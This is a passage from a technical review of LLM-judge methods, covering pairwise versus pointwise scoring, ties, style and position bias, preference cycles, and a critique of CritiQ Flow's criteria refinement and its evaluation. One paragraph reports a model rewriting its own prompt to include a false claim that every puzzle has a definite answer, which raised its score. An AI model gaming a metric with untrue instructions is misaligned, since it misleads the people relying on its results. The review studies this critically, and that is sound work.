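Peng and colleagues also sorted 58,824 documents with both systems. Wettig and colleagues' scorer gave nearly identical ratings to ten documents from the middle of its ranking, while *DataMan* gave them overall scores from 3 to 5. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that pairwise judgments miss differences. But neighbours in such a long sorted list will have similar ratings whatever the method, and texts that match in style can still differ in overall quality.

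Their other objection is that pairwise comparison takes more model calls. Scoring N texts takes N calls, while comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. For 1,000 texts, that is 499,500 calls, or 999,000 in both orders.

A sample of pairs is enough to train a scorer. Wettig and colleagues used about one in every 500,000 possible pairs from 500,000 documents. The choice of judge can affect cost more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise judging. Peng and colleagues used GPT-4 and longer texts, so their pointwise scores cost $13,858, about five times as much as Wettig and colleagues' pairwise verdicts.

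### Why scores tie so often

Larger tests of pairwise comparison and individual scoring use answers to the same request. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired programs that passed every automatic test with programs that failed at least one, and asked judges which was correct. Because the labels are based on correctness rather than human preference, the results don't show which format better predicts what programmers like.

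Ten judges also scored the programs one at a time from 1 to 5. Both programs got the same score in 37% to 60% of pairs, depending on the judge. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, gave the right program a higher score in 46% of pairs, a lower score in 7%, and the same score in the rest. When it compared the programs directly, it picked the right one about 76% of the time. Breaking the ties at random would raise the 46% to about 69%, so ties explain most of the gap.

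This test is somewhat unfair to scoring, because exactly one program in each pair works, so a tie is always a mistake. In ordinary use both programs may work, and then both should get full marks. Comparison also brought back position bias, with some judges' accuracy changing by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct program came first or second.

A longer scale doesn't necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, the two formats did very differently:

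| | Scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference labels, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference labels, ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

When GPT-5 gave two answers the same score but their labels differed, comparing them directly picked the answer with the better label 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many answers that it scored equally. However, Landesberg took the labels as given from an earlier dataset, so agreeing with them doesn't necessarily mean agreeing with people. The advantage over scoring was also less dependable when the task was to pick the best of four answers.

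Another way to break ties is to average the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 5, the weighted score is 4.4, which is unlikely to match another text's score exactly.

Some ties are correct, though, and forcing a judge to choose in those cases produces noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of strong answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Each judge compared each pair 50 times, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the judge's majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat result 95% of the time.

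### When style sways the comparison

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both formats against human verdicts. They used 1,131 verdicts on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one answer follows the instructions and the other looks good but does not. The table shows how well each format agreed with the human verdicts.

| Judge | MT-Bench, scores | MT-Bench, comparison | LLMBar, scores | LLMBar, comparison |
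|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Comparison did better on the ordinary answers in MT-Bench, while scoring did better on the misleading ones in LLMBar. The two results are not quite comparable, because the researchers used weighted scores on LLMBar but plain ones on MT-Bench, where ties may have lowered scoring's accuracy. The harm from comparison also shrinks as judges improve. On LLMBar, comparing instead of scoring lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 16 points, to well below chance, but lowered GPT-4o's by only two points, or six pairs.

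Some of the human verdicts are also debatable. One request was for a witty headline summarising a study that found spinach increases intelligence. People preferred "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" The judge chose "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!", which at least reports the finding.

In 64 of the 100 wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues examined, the judge's explanation correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer, yet the judge still chose it. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer in a separate call, then compare the two with both analyses in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on LLMBar from 68.0% to 78.1% but lowered its MT-Bench score by three points. With PREPAIR, GPT-4o judged only one more LLMBar pair correctly.

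Analyzing each text in a separate call seems to matter. In Guo and colleagues' document prompts, the judge sees both texts when it analyzes each one. When Jeong and colleagues tried a similar setup, GPT-4o mini reached only 68.7%.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering without changing its facts, and repeated the evaluation. Across four open models, about 35% of preferences flipped when the judge compared the two answers, and 9% flipped when it scored each answer separately.

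Those figures probably overstate the advantage of scoring. Human raters might also prefer a more confident or polite answer, but nobody asked them to judge the rewritten answers. Scores on a coarse scale are also less likely to change. On pairs of equally good answers, the scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties.

Tripathi and colleagues ran another, more convincing experiment. They told judges to consider only whether an answer followed three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. When they made the non-compliant answer more assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if the answer broke only one or two of the instructions. The accuracy of scoring barely changed, and this can't be because the scores were too coarse, since they separated good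 answers from bad ones here.

Elaborate writing barely affected GPT-6 Astra in Li and colleagues' tests, so current judges may be much harder to mislead. Style could still mislead them when they compare documents, because a lecture transcript and a polished advertisement differ in style far more than two chatbot answers usually do.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Three comparisons can form a cycle, which no ranking can satisfy. A single score per text can't produce one, because numbers have an order.

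Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare three models' answers in pairs for each of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the models differed greatly in quality and on 8.5% when they were closely matched. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%. These counts include near-ties, such as when A beats B and B beats C but A and C are too close to call. Full cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, occurred on at most 2.9% of instructions for GPT-4 Turbo and 2.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with the 25% expected if a coin flip decided each comparison.

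Cycles can also appear in overall results. When Xu and colleagues used one call per comparison, in random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude beat Qwen. Many leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline and rank them by win rate. With these three results, the choice of baseline decides the winner:

| Baseline | Above 50% against it | Below 50% against it | Resulting order |
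|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | Qwen | Claude | Qwen, Yi, Claude |
| Claude | Yi | Qwen | Yi, Claude, Qwen |
| Qwen | Claude | Yi | Claude, Qwen, Yi |

The cycle disappeared when the researchers averaged two calls in each order. On individual instructions, averaging left 23 cycles among the closely matched models, but in 22 of them the order of the answers changed the preference in at least one comparison. Treating such reversals as ties or sending them to a person, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends, would therefore deal with most of these cycles.

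Comparing every model with every other also avoids relying on a baseline. For 20 models, with both methods corrected for answer length, this put about 177 of the 190 pairs in the same order as Chatbot Arena's human ranking, compared with about 173 for a fixed baseline. A tournament that mostly matches each new model with those closest to it in strength did almost as well with roughly a third of the pairings.

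Separate criteria are a less certain remedy. A judge might produce a cycle because it values clarity in one comparison and depth in the next, and naming the criterion should prevent that. But when GPT-4 Turbo received a checklist it had written itself, the number of cycles stayed at 23. Asking it to reason first raised the number to 47. Combining separate verdicts by majority vote can even create a cycle where none existed:

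| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | B | C |
| Depth | B | C | A |
| Accuracy | C | A | B |

When a judge compares texts on several criteria, the majority verdicts can form a cycle even if the judge is consistent on each criterion. Suppose text A beats B on clarity and accuracy, B beats C on clarity and depth, and C beats A on depth and accuracy. Each text then beats one of the others and loses to the other. This is Condorcet's paradox, known from elections since the eighteenth century. Turning each criterion's verdicts into scores before adding them up avoids it.

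Separate criteria can still make the verdicts more reliable. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied 19 judges and found that all 171 pairs of judges agreed more on a stable set of specific attributes than on which answer was better overall. With all 87 attributes included, this was true of only 95 pairs, so a criterion helps only if judges can apply it consistently. Separate criteria can also improve agreement with people. In CriterAlign, a method for judging answers, this agreement rose from 55.0% to 61.8% when the judge compared the answers on each criterion.

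### Choosing a format

Comparing two texts works better than scoring each one for ranking texts of similar quality, choosing between two drafts, or collecting judgments to train a scorer. It especially suits criteria such as writing style, where it is hard to say exactly what a score of 7 means. The judge should see each pair in both orders and consider one criterion at a time. For a large collection, comparing a sample of the pairs is enough.

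Scoring is better when a text has to meet a fixed standard. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, tests judges on marking students' mathematics against a reference answer. A comparison could show which of two solutions is better, but not whether either deserves to pass. Scoring is also safer if writers can tailor their style to the judge. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, those models rose much further in a ranking based on comparisons than in one based on scores.

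A developer could also combine the two formats by scoring every text and comparing only those that tie, since comparison helped most with ties in Landesberg's test. Training on comparisons can also improve a judge that scores texts one at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) added pairs made from the original examples to a small judge's training data. In a test with one text at a time, the judge's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each label equal weight, rose by 2.5 points to 90.4.

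## How are criteria for code, math and logic generated and refined?

Guo and colleagues wanted criteria that reflect what people value in training text, without having people write them. Their method, CritiQ Flow, takes criteria from published papers and a language model, then revises them to match human judgments on 25 to 30 pairs of documents per subject. The documents are Python files for code, mathematical web pages for math, and general text for logic.

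Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is fairly cheap to run, serves as the judge and compares texts on one criterion at a time. OpenAI's more expensive GPT-4o serves as the manager, writing criteria and revising their descriptions based on the judge's mistakes.

### Finding the first 20 criteria

Guo and colleagues started with a knowledge base of 342 criteria. To build it, they collected the papers cited by datasets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. GPT-4o mini used the titles and abstracts to pick out papers that introduced a dataset, then summarised how each one separated good data from bad. Guo and colleagues prompted the model for criteria general enough to use on other datasets.

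Dataset papers cover many kinds of data, so a model then checks each criterion separately with a yes-or-no question about whether it applies to the subject. The judge tries every remaining criterion on all the human preference pairs. The 20 that best match the human verdicts go forward, provided each matches on more than half of the pairs it decides. If fewer than 20 qualify, the manager writes the rest.

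Ranking many candidate criteria on so few pairs favours those that match people's choices by chance. If a judge guessed independently on 100 useless criteria, there would be about an even chance that at least one matched people on 19 or more of 25 pairs. Matching on 19 pairs is 76% agreement, which looks good, but the thresholds in the next stage would still remove a criterion with that score.

### Three requests to the manager

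When the manager has to write the initial criteria itself, it is instructed to list 20 for each subject. The code criteria cover how people compare the overall quality of two Python files. The math criteria are for evaluating whether a text is high-quality math data, and the logic criteria are for telling which of two texts is more logical.

Only the code request mentions people. The math request concerns a single text, so it may produce pass-or-fail requirements rather than criteria for comparing texts. "Contains no mathematical errors" is a sensible requirement, but it can't be used to choose between two correct pages. The logic request is for a comparison, but of one quality rather than overall merit.

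The manager's prompts don't include the raters' written guidelines. The math guidelines list logical structure, rigour, teaching value, conceptual depth and technical accuracy. A capable model would probably generate most of these criteria without the guidelines.

The logic guidelines are harder to guess. Raters had to pick the text that better "requires and promotes logical thinking", which may not be the more logical one. A one-line syllogism is logical but demands little of the reader. A long article that makes the reader connect several pieces of evidence could beat it, even if one of the article's arguments is weak. Simple chronological stories and ambiguous literary writing also count against a text under the guidelines. The human verdicts on logic therefore contain information that is missing from the request, and the manager can learn more from them than from the verdicts on math.

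### Keep, rewrite or discard

In each round, the judge first compares every pair on every criterion, which takes 500 calls for code (20 criteria on 25 pairs) and 600 for math or logic. The majority of the verdicts on a pair decides which text wins overall. But what happens to a criterion depends on its own accuracy, which is how often the judge's verdicts on that criterion agree with people's, excluding pairs where the judge abstained.

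| | Code | Math | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference pairs | 25 | 30 | 30 |
| Rounds | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Keep if accuracy is at least | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Discard if accuracy is at most | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Right verdicts needed to keep, with no abstentions | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| Right verdicts that lead to a rewrite, with no abstentions | 21 or 22 | 22 or 23 | 22 or 23 |

The manager replaces discarded criteria with new ones, and the system keeps a list of the discarded ones so that the manager doesn't propose them again. Guo and colleagues note that new criteria are usually vague because the judge hasn't tried them yet.

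For a criterion between the two thresholds, the manager reviews the wrong verdicts one by one. It sees both texts, the human choice and the judge's reasoning, then explains the mistake and suggests how to improve the description. It then combines all the suggestions into a new description. The judge tests this on the same pairs in the next round, and the new description replaces the old one only if accuracy has not fallen.

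The researchers record every version and choose the most accurate at the end. The final threshold, apparently the minimum accuracy for entering the finished rubric, is 90% for code, 70% for math and 80% for logic. A math criterion could therefore be included even if it never rose above the rewriting range. Guo and colleagues chose these settings after trying several by hand, but they don't specify which pairs they used to compare them.

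The range of scores that leads to a rewrite is so narrow that it contains only two possible scores if the judge never abstains. A math criterion that would match people on 75% of pairs in the long run is in the middle of this range, but on a random set of 30 pairs it is about equally likely to be kept, rewritten or added to the list of failures. Some decent criteria will therefore be permanently lost because of a few unlucky pairs.

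A judge can also be marked wrong when it has applied its criterion correctly, because the raters said only which text was better overall, and that verdict is used for every criterion. Suppose one file sorts a list faster, the other is a clearer tutorial, and the raters prefer the tutorial. A judge that picks the first file for efficiency is right about efficiency, but the manager receives this as an incorrect case. Describing efficiency better wouldn't fix the verdict. The manager can only instruct the judge to abstain on such pairs or shift the criterion towards something else that the raters liked.

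### Accuracy when the judge abstains

The formula for a criterion's accuracy is:

accuracy = pairs on which the judge matches people / (all pairs − pairs on which it abstains)

Suppose the judge abstains on 18 of 30 pairs, matches people on 11 and disagrees on one. Its accuracy is 11 / (30 − 18), or 92%, well above the threshold for keeping a math or logic criterion. But that figure comes from 12 verdicts, and the judge matched people on only 37% of all the pairs.

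If the judge decides all 30 pairs on a criterion and gets 23 right, the criterion's accuracy is 77% and the manager has to rewrite it. By a rough count, though, this criterion is more useful than the narrow one. It adds 23 right votes and seven wrong ones to the majority decisions, a surplus of 16, while the narrow criterion adds 11 right and one wrong, a surplus of ten.

The easiest way to raise a criterion's accuracy is to rewrite its description so that the judge abstains more often. If the judge abstains on exactly the seven pairs it got wrong, accuracy rises from 77% to 100% with no new correct verdicts. This would be a real improvement, since it removes seven wrong votes. But a description that also made the judge abstain on 12 of the pairs it got right would get the same 100% score, with only 11 verdicts left. Several code criteria did reach 100% during refinement.

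Research on judges that abstain usually treats agreement and the share of pairs judged as a trade-off. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), for example, uses a confidence threshold to control the balance. CritiQ Flow measures how often the judge abstains but does not use that rate to decide which criteria to keep.

Narrow criteria are also more likely to reach the 80% threshold by luck. The table shows the chance of reaching it on a random set of pairs, for a judge that guesses and for one with a long-run accuracy of 75%.

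| Verdicts given | Right verdicts needed | Chance if guessing | Chance if 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 0.07% | 35% |
| 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 39% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 63% |

Almost no useless criteria would pass the threshold by chance with 30 verdicts, but nearly 20% would with only five. Requiring a minimum number of verdicts would prevent this without using extra resources.

The usual margin of error is misleading for samples this small. For 11 right verdicts out of 12, it gives an impossible range of 76% to 107%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), tends to understate uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred items. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, gives 65% to 99% for the same 11 out of 12. For a criterion with eight right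 verdicts out of eight, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 68% to 100%. Both Wilson intervals extend below 80%, so neither criterion has clearly passed an 80% threshold.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) gives a stricter way to decide when an abstaining judge is accurate enough. The method, tested on pairs of answers, sets a confidence cutoff that keeps the expected error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. On the labelled pairs used to set the cutoff, the number of errors plus one must not exceed the limit times the number of accepted verdicts. With one error in 12 verdicts, the lowest passing limit is 2/12, or 17%, about twice the observed error rate. A 10% limit would require 20 verdicts with one error, or ten with none. Even this test would be too lenient for CritiQ Flow, which picks the best of many criteria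 instead of setting one cutoff for one judge.

### How "algorithm efficiency" changed

The manager wrote the original description of "algorithm efficiency" itself. It then produced this revision after reading the judge's wrong verdicts:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare | Running time, memory use and performance on inputs of different sizes | The same |
| How to compare it | See which code scales and performs better | Answer four questions, on computing steps, memory, input size and room for improvement |
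| When it applies | Especially in competitive programming and where performance is critical | When both files contain algorithms that the judge can analyse |
| When to abstain | Not mentioned | Configuration or setup files, files with very different purposes, code that mainly calls other services, incomplete or trivial algorithms |
| What to ignore | Not mentioned | Style, structure and apparent complexity, unless they affect efficiency |
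| Length | 56 words | About 400 words |

The definition of efficiency hardly changed. Most of the new text is about when to apply the criterion and when to abstain. The manager's instructions encourage this by calling for a description that helps the judge either choose correctly or recognise when the criterion doesn't apply, and the accuracy formula rewards both.

In one of the new examples, the judge is supposed to abstain when comparing a configuration file with a data-processing algorithm. This makes sense because a configuration file has no efficiency to compare. But the raters' guidelines favour solutions to algorithm problems over configuration files, so the raters' choice would have been easy to predict. Although the new description defines efficiency better, it may therefore be less useful for predicting what the raters chose.

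A scoring rule that penalizes wrongly giving up can have the opposite effect on a prompt. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise its own prompts for logic puzzles in which "unknown" was occasionally the right answer. One of the best prompts included an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely and the false statement that every puzzle had a definite solution. Accuracy rose because the model had been giving up too often, and each wrong "unknown" counted as a mistake. CritiQ Flow does not penalize giving up, and its rewritten descriptions contain long lists of reasons to do it.

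Not all the additions have a purpose. The new description of "algorithm efficiency" ends with a sentence saying that the improved wording reduces ambiguity. This looks like a remark from the manager to whoever requested the rewrite, but it became part of the prompt, so the judge has to process it with every pair.

### From flawed reasoning to error handling

The "error analysis" criterion came from the knowledge base, and its original description was unrelated to programming. It required a thorough analysis of flaws in reasoning, including the causes of errors and the correct reasoning at that point. This might suit a collection of worked solutions with corrections, but Python files rarely contain such analysis.

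In the rewritten version, the judge looks for code that anticipates and handles failures. Signs of this include input checks, logging, tests of unusual cases, comments that explain error handling, and exception blocks, which specify what a program should do when an operation fails. The judge should abstain on configuration files, boilerplate and files that only import other code, and when neither file handles errors.

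The rewritten criterion keeps only the original's name and a few phrases about reasoning. The manager effectively invented a new criterion, and anyone who saw only the list of names would not notice. The new version is better for code, but it is unclear why the original passed the earlier checks. A model must have answered yes when asked whether the original applied to Python. The original's accuracy must also have been between 80% and 90%, because under the refinement rule for code, the manager discards or keeps criteria outside that range instead of rewriting them.

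With a description that barely makes sense for Python, the judge agreed with the raters on more than 80% of the pairs it decided. It may have decided very few pairs. It may also have relied on its general impression of the two files, which would make the wording of a criterion less important than it seems. Either way, high accuracy on the human-rated pairs doesn't show that the judge is applying the criterion as written.

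The raters' guidelines for code don't mention error handling either. They favour well-structured, self-contained files with a clear purpose, which may be more likely to handle errors. If so, the criterion can match the raters' verdicts without describing anything they cared about. It would then fail on a collection where complete, readable files don't usually include error handling, such as short programs written for teaching.

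### When refinement goes too far

Guo and colleagues found that refining a criterion further doesn't always make it more accurate, especially if its description is already good. They warn that too much refinement can cause overfitting, where a description suits the pairs used to write it but not new ones. To prevent this, they encourage the manager to keep criteria simple and concise. But in the prompts they also ask for specific and detailed descriptions, and the published examples run to hundreds of words.

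In one of those examples, "commented context", the manager rewrites a criterion it has already refined. Under the existing description, the judge should value useful comments over numerous ones and abstain on simple, self-explanatory files. The new version adds a five-step procedure, more exceptions and a closing summary, but hardly any new standards.

In *TextReg*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in prompts that models rewrite repeatedly, which get longer and fill up with rules for individual cases. A prompt for a counting task might gain a rule to count tomatoes as vegetables, whereas a general rule would be to list every item before giving the total. To prevent this, they sort suggested changes into general rules, patches for one case and matters of style, and keep only the general rules. CritiQ Flow could use a similar filter, since each of the manager's suggestions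 comes from a single wrong verdict.

Accuracy on the 25 code pairs rose steadily from round to round, which Guo and colleagues present as evidence that refinement works, but their method almost guaranteed some rise. It uses those same pairs to remove the least accurate criteria, reject any rewrite that lowers accuracy and keep the best version of each criterion, so even random rewrites would tend to produce an upward trend.

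Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how misleading such scores can be. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school math problems, and kept a rewrite only if it scored better on a fixed set of items. Only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first were real improvements. With 16 items in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items; with 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

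These were not judging tasks, and the models had up to 20 rounds with four rewrites in each, so the gap for CritiQ Flow may be smaller. But its 25 to 30 pairs are much closer to 16 than to 256. Ties on small sets can also be misleading. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim. Two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by more than eight points on 120 new examples. CritiQ Flow accepts a rewrite that only ties with the old description, so a worse description can replace a better one without the scores showing it.

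Rewriting may be less prone to overfitting than this suggests. Melcer and colleagues ran a prompt-rewriting method through the same 30 training questions ten times and found no sign of overfitting. Accuracy on those questions was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. In most of their tests, even deliberately wrong answer labels did no measurable harm. They think the prompts improved mainly by adding general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely used anything specific to one question.

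These results are compatible with Hu and Tang's. Melcer and colleagues tested whether rewriting makes a prompt fit its training questions too closely, while Hu and Tang measured the effect of selecting the best scorer on a small set. CritiQ Flow rewrites descriptions and selects the best scorers using the same pairs, so its training accuracies will be too high even if the descriptions contain only sensible general advice.

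Testing on new pairs gives an estimate of how much selection biased the reported gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 items that had played no part in selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. Guo and colleagues have larger test sets of human verdicts, with 70 to 193 pairs per subject, which can reveal criteria that did well only by chance. But Fu and colleagues point out that an overfitted prompt can keep working on new examples from the same source and fail on different ones, so test pairs from the same collection of Python files can't show whether the criteria would suit, for example, a company's private code.

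## How well did the refined criteria match human raters?

Guo and colleagues tested CritiQ Flow on several hundred human preference pairs that it had not used to choose or refine criteria. These pairs came from the same three collections as the refinement pairs, which were Python files from the Stack v2, math pages from OpenWebMath and general web text from Zyda-2. With the refined criteria, the judge picked the text that the raters preferred in 87.32% of pairs, averaged over the three subjects. The direct judge, which got the same prompt without a criterion, agreed with the raters in 75.96%.

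| Method | Code | Math | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 82.02% | 72.86% | 72.99% | 75.96% |
| TextGrad (automatic prompt rewriting) | 72.70% | 78.57% | 75.22% | 75.50% |
| Writing style only | 73.03% | 52.86% | 59.70% | 61.86% |
| Facts and trivia only | 76.40% | 44.29% | 84.33% | 68.34% |
| Educational value only | 85.39% | 68.57% | 84.33% | 79.43% |
| Required expertise only | 79.21% | 52.86% | 84.33% | 72.13% |
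| CritiQ Flow | 89.33% | 84.57% | 88.06% | 87.32% |

The figures are averages of five runs, and the last column weights each subject equally. CritiQ Flow agreed with the raters on about 13 more pairs than the direct judge in code, 8 more in math and 20 more in logic. If A and B were the better text about equally often, CritiQ Flow's average corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75, compared with 0.52 for the direct judge. Only CritiQ Flow's kappa exceeds the minimum of 0.61 that Arawjo recommends.

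### One criterion in three subjects

Wettig and colleagues wrote the four single criteria in the table for general web text, and how often these criteria agreed with the raters varied widely by subject. The facts and trivia criterion matched the raters on 84.33% of logic pairs but on only 31 of the 70 math pairs (44.29%), about the rate expected by chance.

The raters' guidelines may explain this. The guidelines for logic count against stories and literary writing, so a factual article would usually beat a piece of fiction. Nearly every math page contains facts, and having more obscure facts has little to do with whether a proof is clear.

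Educational value did best on average, probably because the code and math guidelines both favour texts that help people learn. It came within seven pairs of CritiQ Flow on code and within five on logic, but on math it was 11 pairs behind and did worse than the direct judge. So a question that people wrote for other purposes, without any human preference pairs from this test, did nearly as well as 20 refined criteria in two of the three subjects.

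The comparison also favours CritiQ Flow because it combines about 20 verdicts on each pair, while each of the four older criteria gets one. Guo and colleagues didn't try a majority vote among the four. They also kept the older criteria's original prompts, which leave no room for written reasoning, so some of the gap may come from the prompt format.

Three criteria in the table (facts and trivia, educational value, and required expertise) have the same score on logic, 84.33%, or 113 of 134 pairs. Verdicts on these criteria overlap, so their scores could be similar, but an exact three-way tie would be quite a coincidence. It may be a copying error, so the logic figures for these criteria deserve some caution.

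### Why automatic prompt rewriting did worse

TextGrad (Yuksekgonul et al., 2024) uses separate model calls to run a prompt on an example, criticize the result in writing, and rewrite the prompt to address the criticism. The method is named after the gradient, which training algorithms use to adjust a neural network, because the criticism plays a similar role. TextGrad started from the direct judge's prompt and produced one new prompt per subject.

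Guo and colleagues conclude that TextGrad can improve on the direct judge, and it did so by four pairs on math and three on logic. But it did worse by about 17 pairs on code, which left its average slightly below the direct judge's.

The rewritten code prompt covers readability, efficiency, maintainability and compliance with PEP 8, Python's style guide. A programmer might check these when reviewing a colleague's work. The raters, however, were choosing files to learn from, and their guidelines penalize code that is too simple or that makes no sense without the rest of a project. A model using the rewritten prompt could therefore choose a tidy but trivial file over one the raters preferred.

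The other two prompts also describe the task inaccurately. The math prompt calls the texts "solutions", although they are web pages, and asks about correctness, clarity, logical reasoning and rigour. The logic prompt asks which text is more logically consistent, whereas the raters chose the text that better requires and promotes logical thinking. Both prompts still did a little better than the direct judge, so a roughly correct criterion can apparently still help.

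It is unclear which data TextGrad learned from. Guo and colleagues write that they used the same training set as for CritiQ Flow, which would be the 25 or 30 human preference pairs. But their symbol for it refers to the 25,000 pairs per subject that the judge labelled using CritiQ's criteria. The symbol is probably a mistake. If it isn't, TextGrad was learning to imitate another judge, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well it learns from people.

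A second prompt optimiser, DRPO, seems to have done even worse on code. Wizwand's leaderboard *Text-Based Optimization on Code Domain (test)*, which includes the CritiQ results, lists it at 68.99%, 13 points below the direct judge. So revising a prompt automatically doesn't always improve agreement with human raters.

### What the human pairs contributed

CritiQ Flow's two main parts besides voting are a knowledge base of criteria from published papers and refinement based on the judge's mistakes. Guo and colleagues removed each in turn, then both. This kind of test, called an ablation, is directly relevant to whether model-written criteria can work without human examples.

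| Criteria | Use of the human pairs | Code | Math | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct judge) | None | 82.02% | 72.86% | 72.99% | 75.96% |
| Written by the manager, unrefined | None | 83.03% | 76.29% | 68.36% | 75.89% |
| From the knowledge base, unrefined | Ranking criteria | 86.40% | 78.00% | 85.97% | 83.46% |
| Written by the manager, refined | Finding and fixing mistakes | 87.19% | 82.57% | 81.64% | 83.80% |
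| From the knowledge base, refined | Both | 89.33% | 84.57% | 88.06% | 87.32% |

The second row shows the results with self-generated criteria. GPT-4o wrote 20 criteria and the judge voted on each, but average agreement was the same as with no criteria. The criteria raised agreement slightly on code and math but lowered it by 4.6 points on logic.

The result for logic was probably poor because the manager's instructions did not match what the raters were looking for. The direct judge had a similar problem, since it was asked only which text is more logical. Twenty detailed descriptions of the wrong quality may have made the judge that used the criteria look for that quality more consistently.

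Human pairs helped most where the request was furthest from what the raters wanted. Refining the manager's own criteria raised agreement by 13.3 points on logic, 6.3 on math and 4.2 on code. Starting from the knowledge base instead, without refinement, raised it by 17.6 points on logic but only 1.7 on math.

The 20 knowledge base criteria were selected using the human-rated pairs, so the 83.46% result could reflect good ideas from the literature, good selection or both.

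Two further tests, neither of which Guo and colleagues report, could separate these explanations. In one, the judge would use relevant criteria drawn at random from the knowledge base, without ranking them. In the other, the manager would write a few hundred criteria of its own, and the human-rated pairs would be used only to pick the best 20. If those 20 did as well as criteria from the knowledge base, the published papers would be unnecessary.

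Refinement adds 7.9 points to the manager's criteria but only 3.9 to those from the knowledge base. Refinement helps partly by correcting a poor starting list, and the knowledge base's list needs less correction because its criteria have already been ranked on the human pairs.

### Twenty votes or one prompt

To measure what majority voting adds, Guo and colleagues also put all the refined criteria into a single prompt and asked for one verdict. Average agreement fell from 87.32% to 83.51%. It dropped by 5.2 points on code, 3.4 on math and 2.8 on logic.

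Voting therefore accounts for 3.8 of the 11.4 points that CritiQ Flow gained over the direct judge. The other 7.6 came from criteria that the judge could apply in a single call. The single prompt is also a fairer comparison with TextGrad, which produces one prompt too. It still scored eight points higher than TextGrad.

A prompt with all the refined descriptions may be thousands of words long before the texts begin, and the judgment may then depend on only a few criteria or a general impression. Using a separate call for each criterion prevents this, but it raises agreement by less than four points and takes about 20 times as many calls, or roughly 500,000 for 25,000 pairs.

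The criteria also evidently share many of their mistakes, as expected when one model reads the same two texts each time. If 19 criteria were each right on 70% of pairs and made unrelated mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. CritiQ Flow reached 85% to 89%, even though it selects criteria that are right on at least 70% of the training pairs.

Position bias may be one shared mistake. If text A comes first in every call, a preference for the first text pushes all the votes on a pair in the same direction, and voting can't remove it. Alternating the order from one criterion to the next would cancel some of the bias without adding calls.

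Abstention may explain some of the direct judge's deficit. Its prompt allows it to answer None, and Guo and colleagues apparently counted an abstention as a failure to match, since every method's percentages are consistent with a denominator of all the test pairs. A majority vote rarely ends without a winner, so methods that use one would seldom lose agreement this way. The direct judge's abstention rate is unpublished, but if it abstained on 8% of pairs and would have guessed half of them correctly, forcing it to choose would raise its agreement by four points and close about a third of the gap with CritiQ Flow.

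### Raters who wrote the paper

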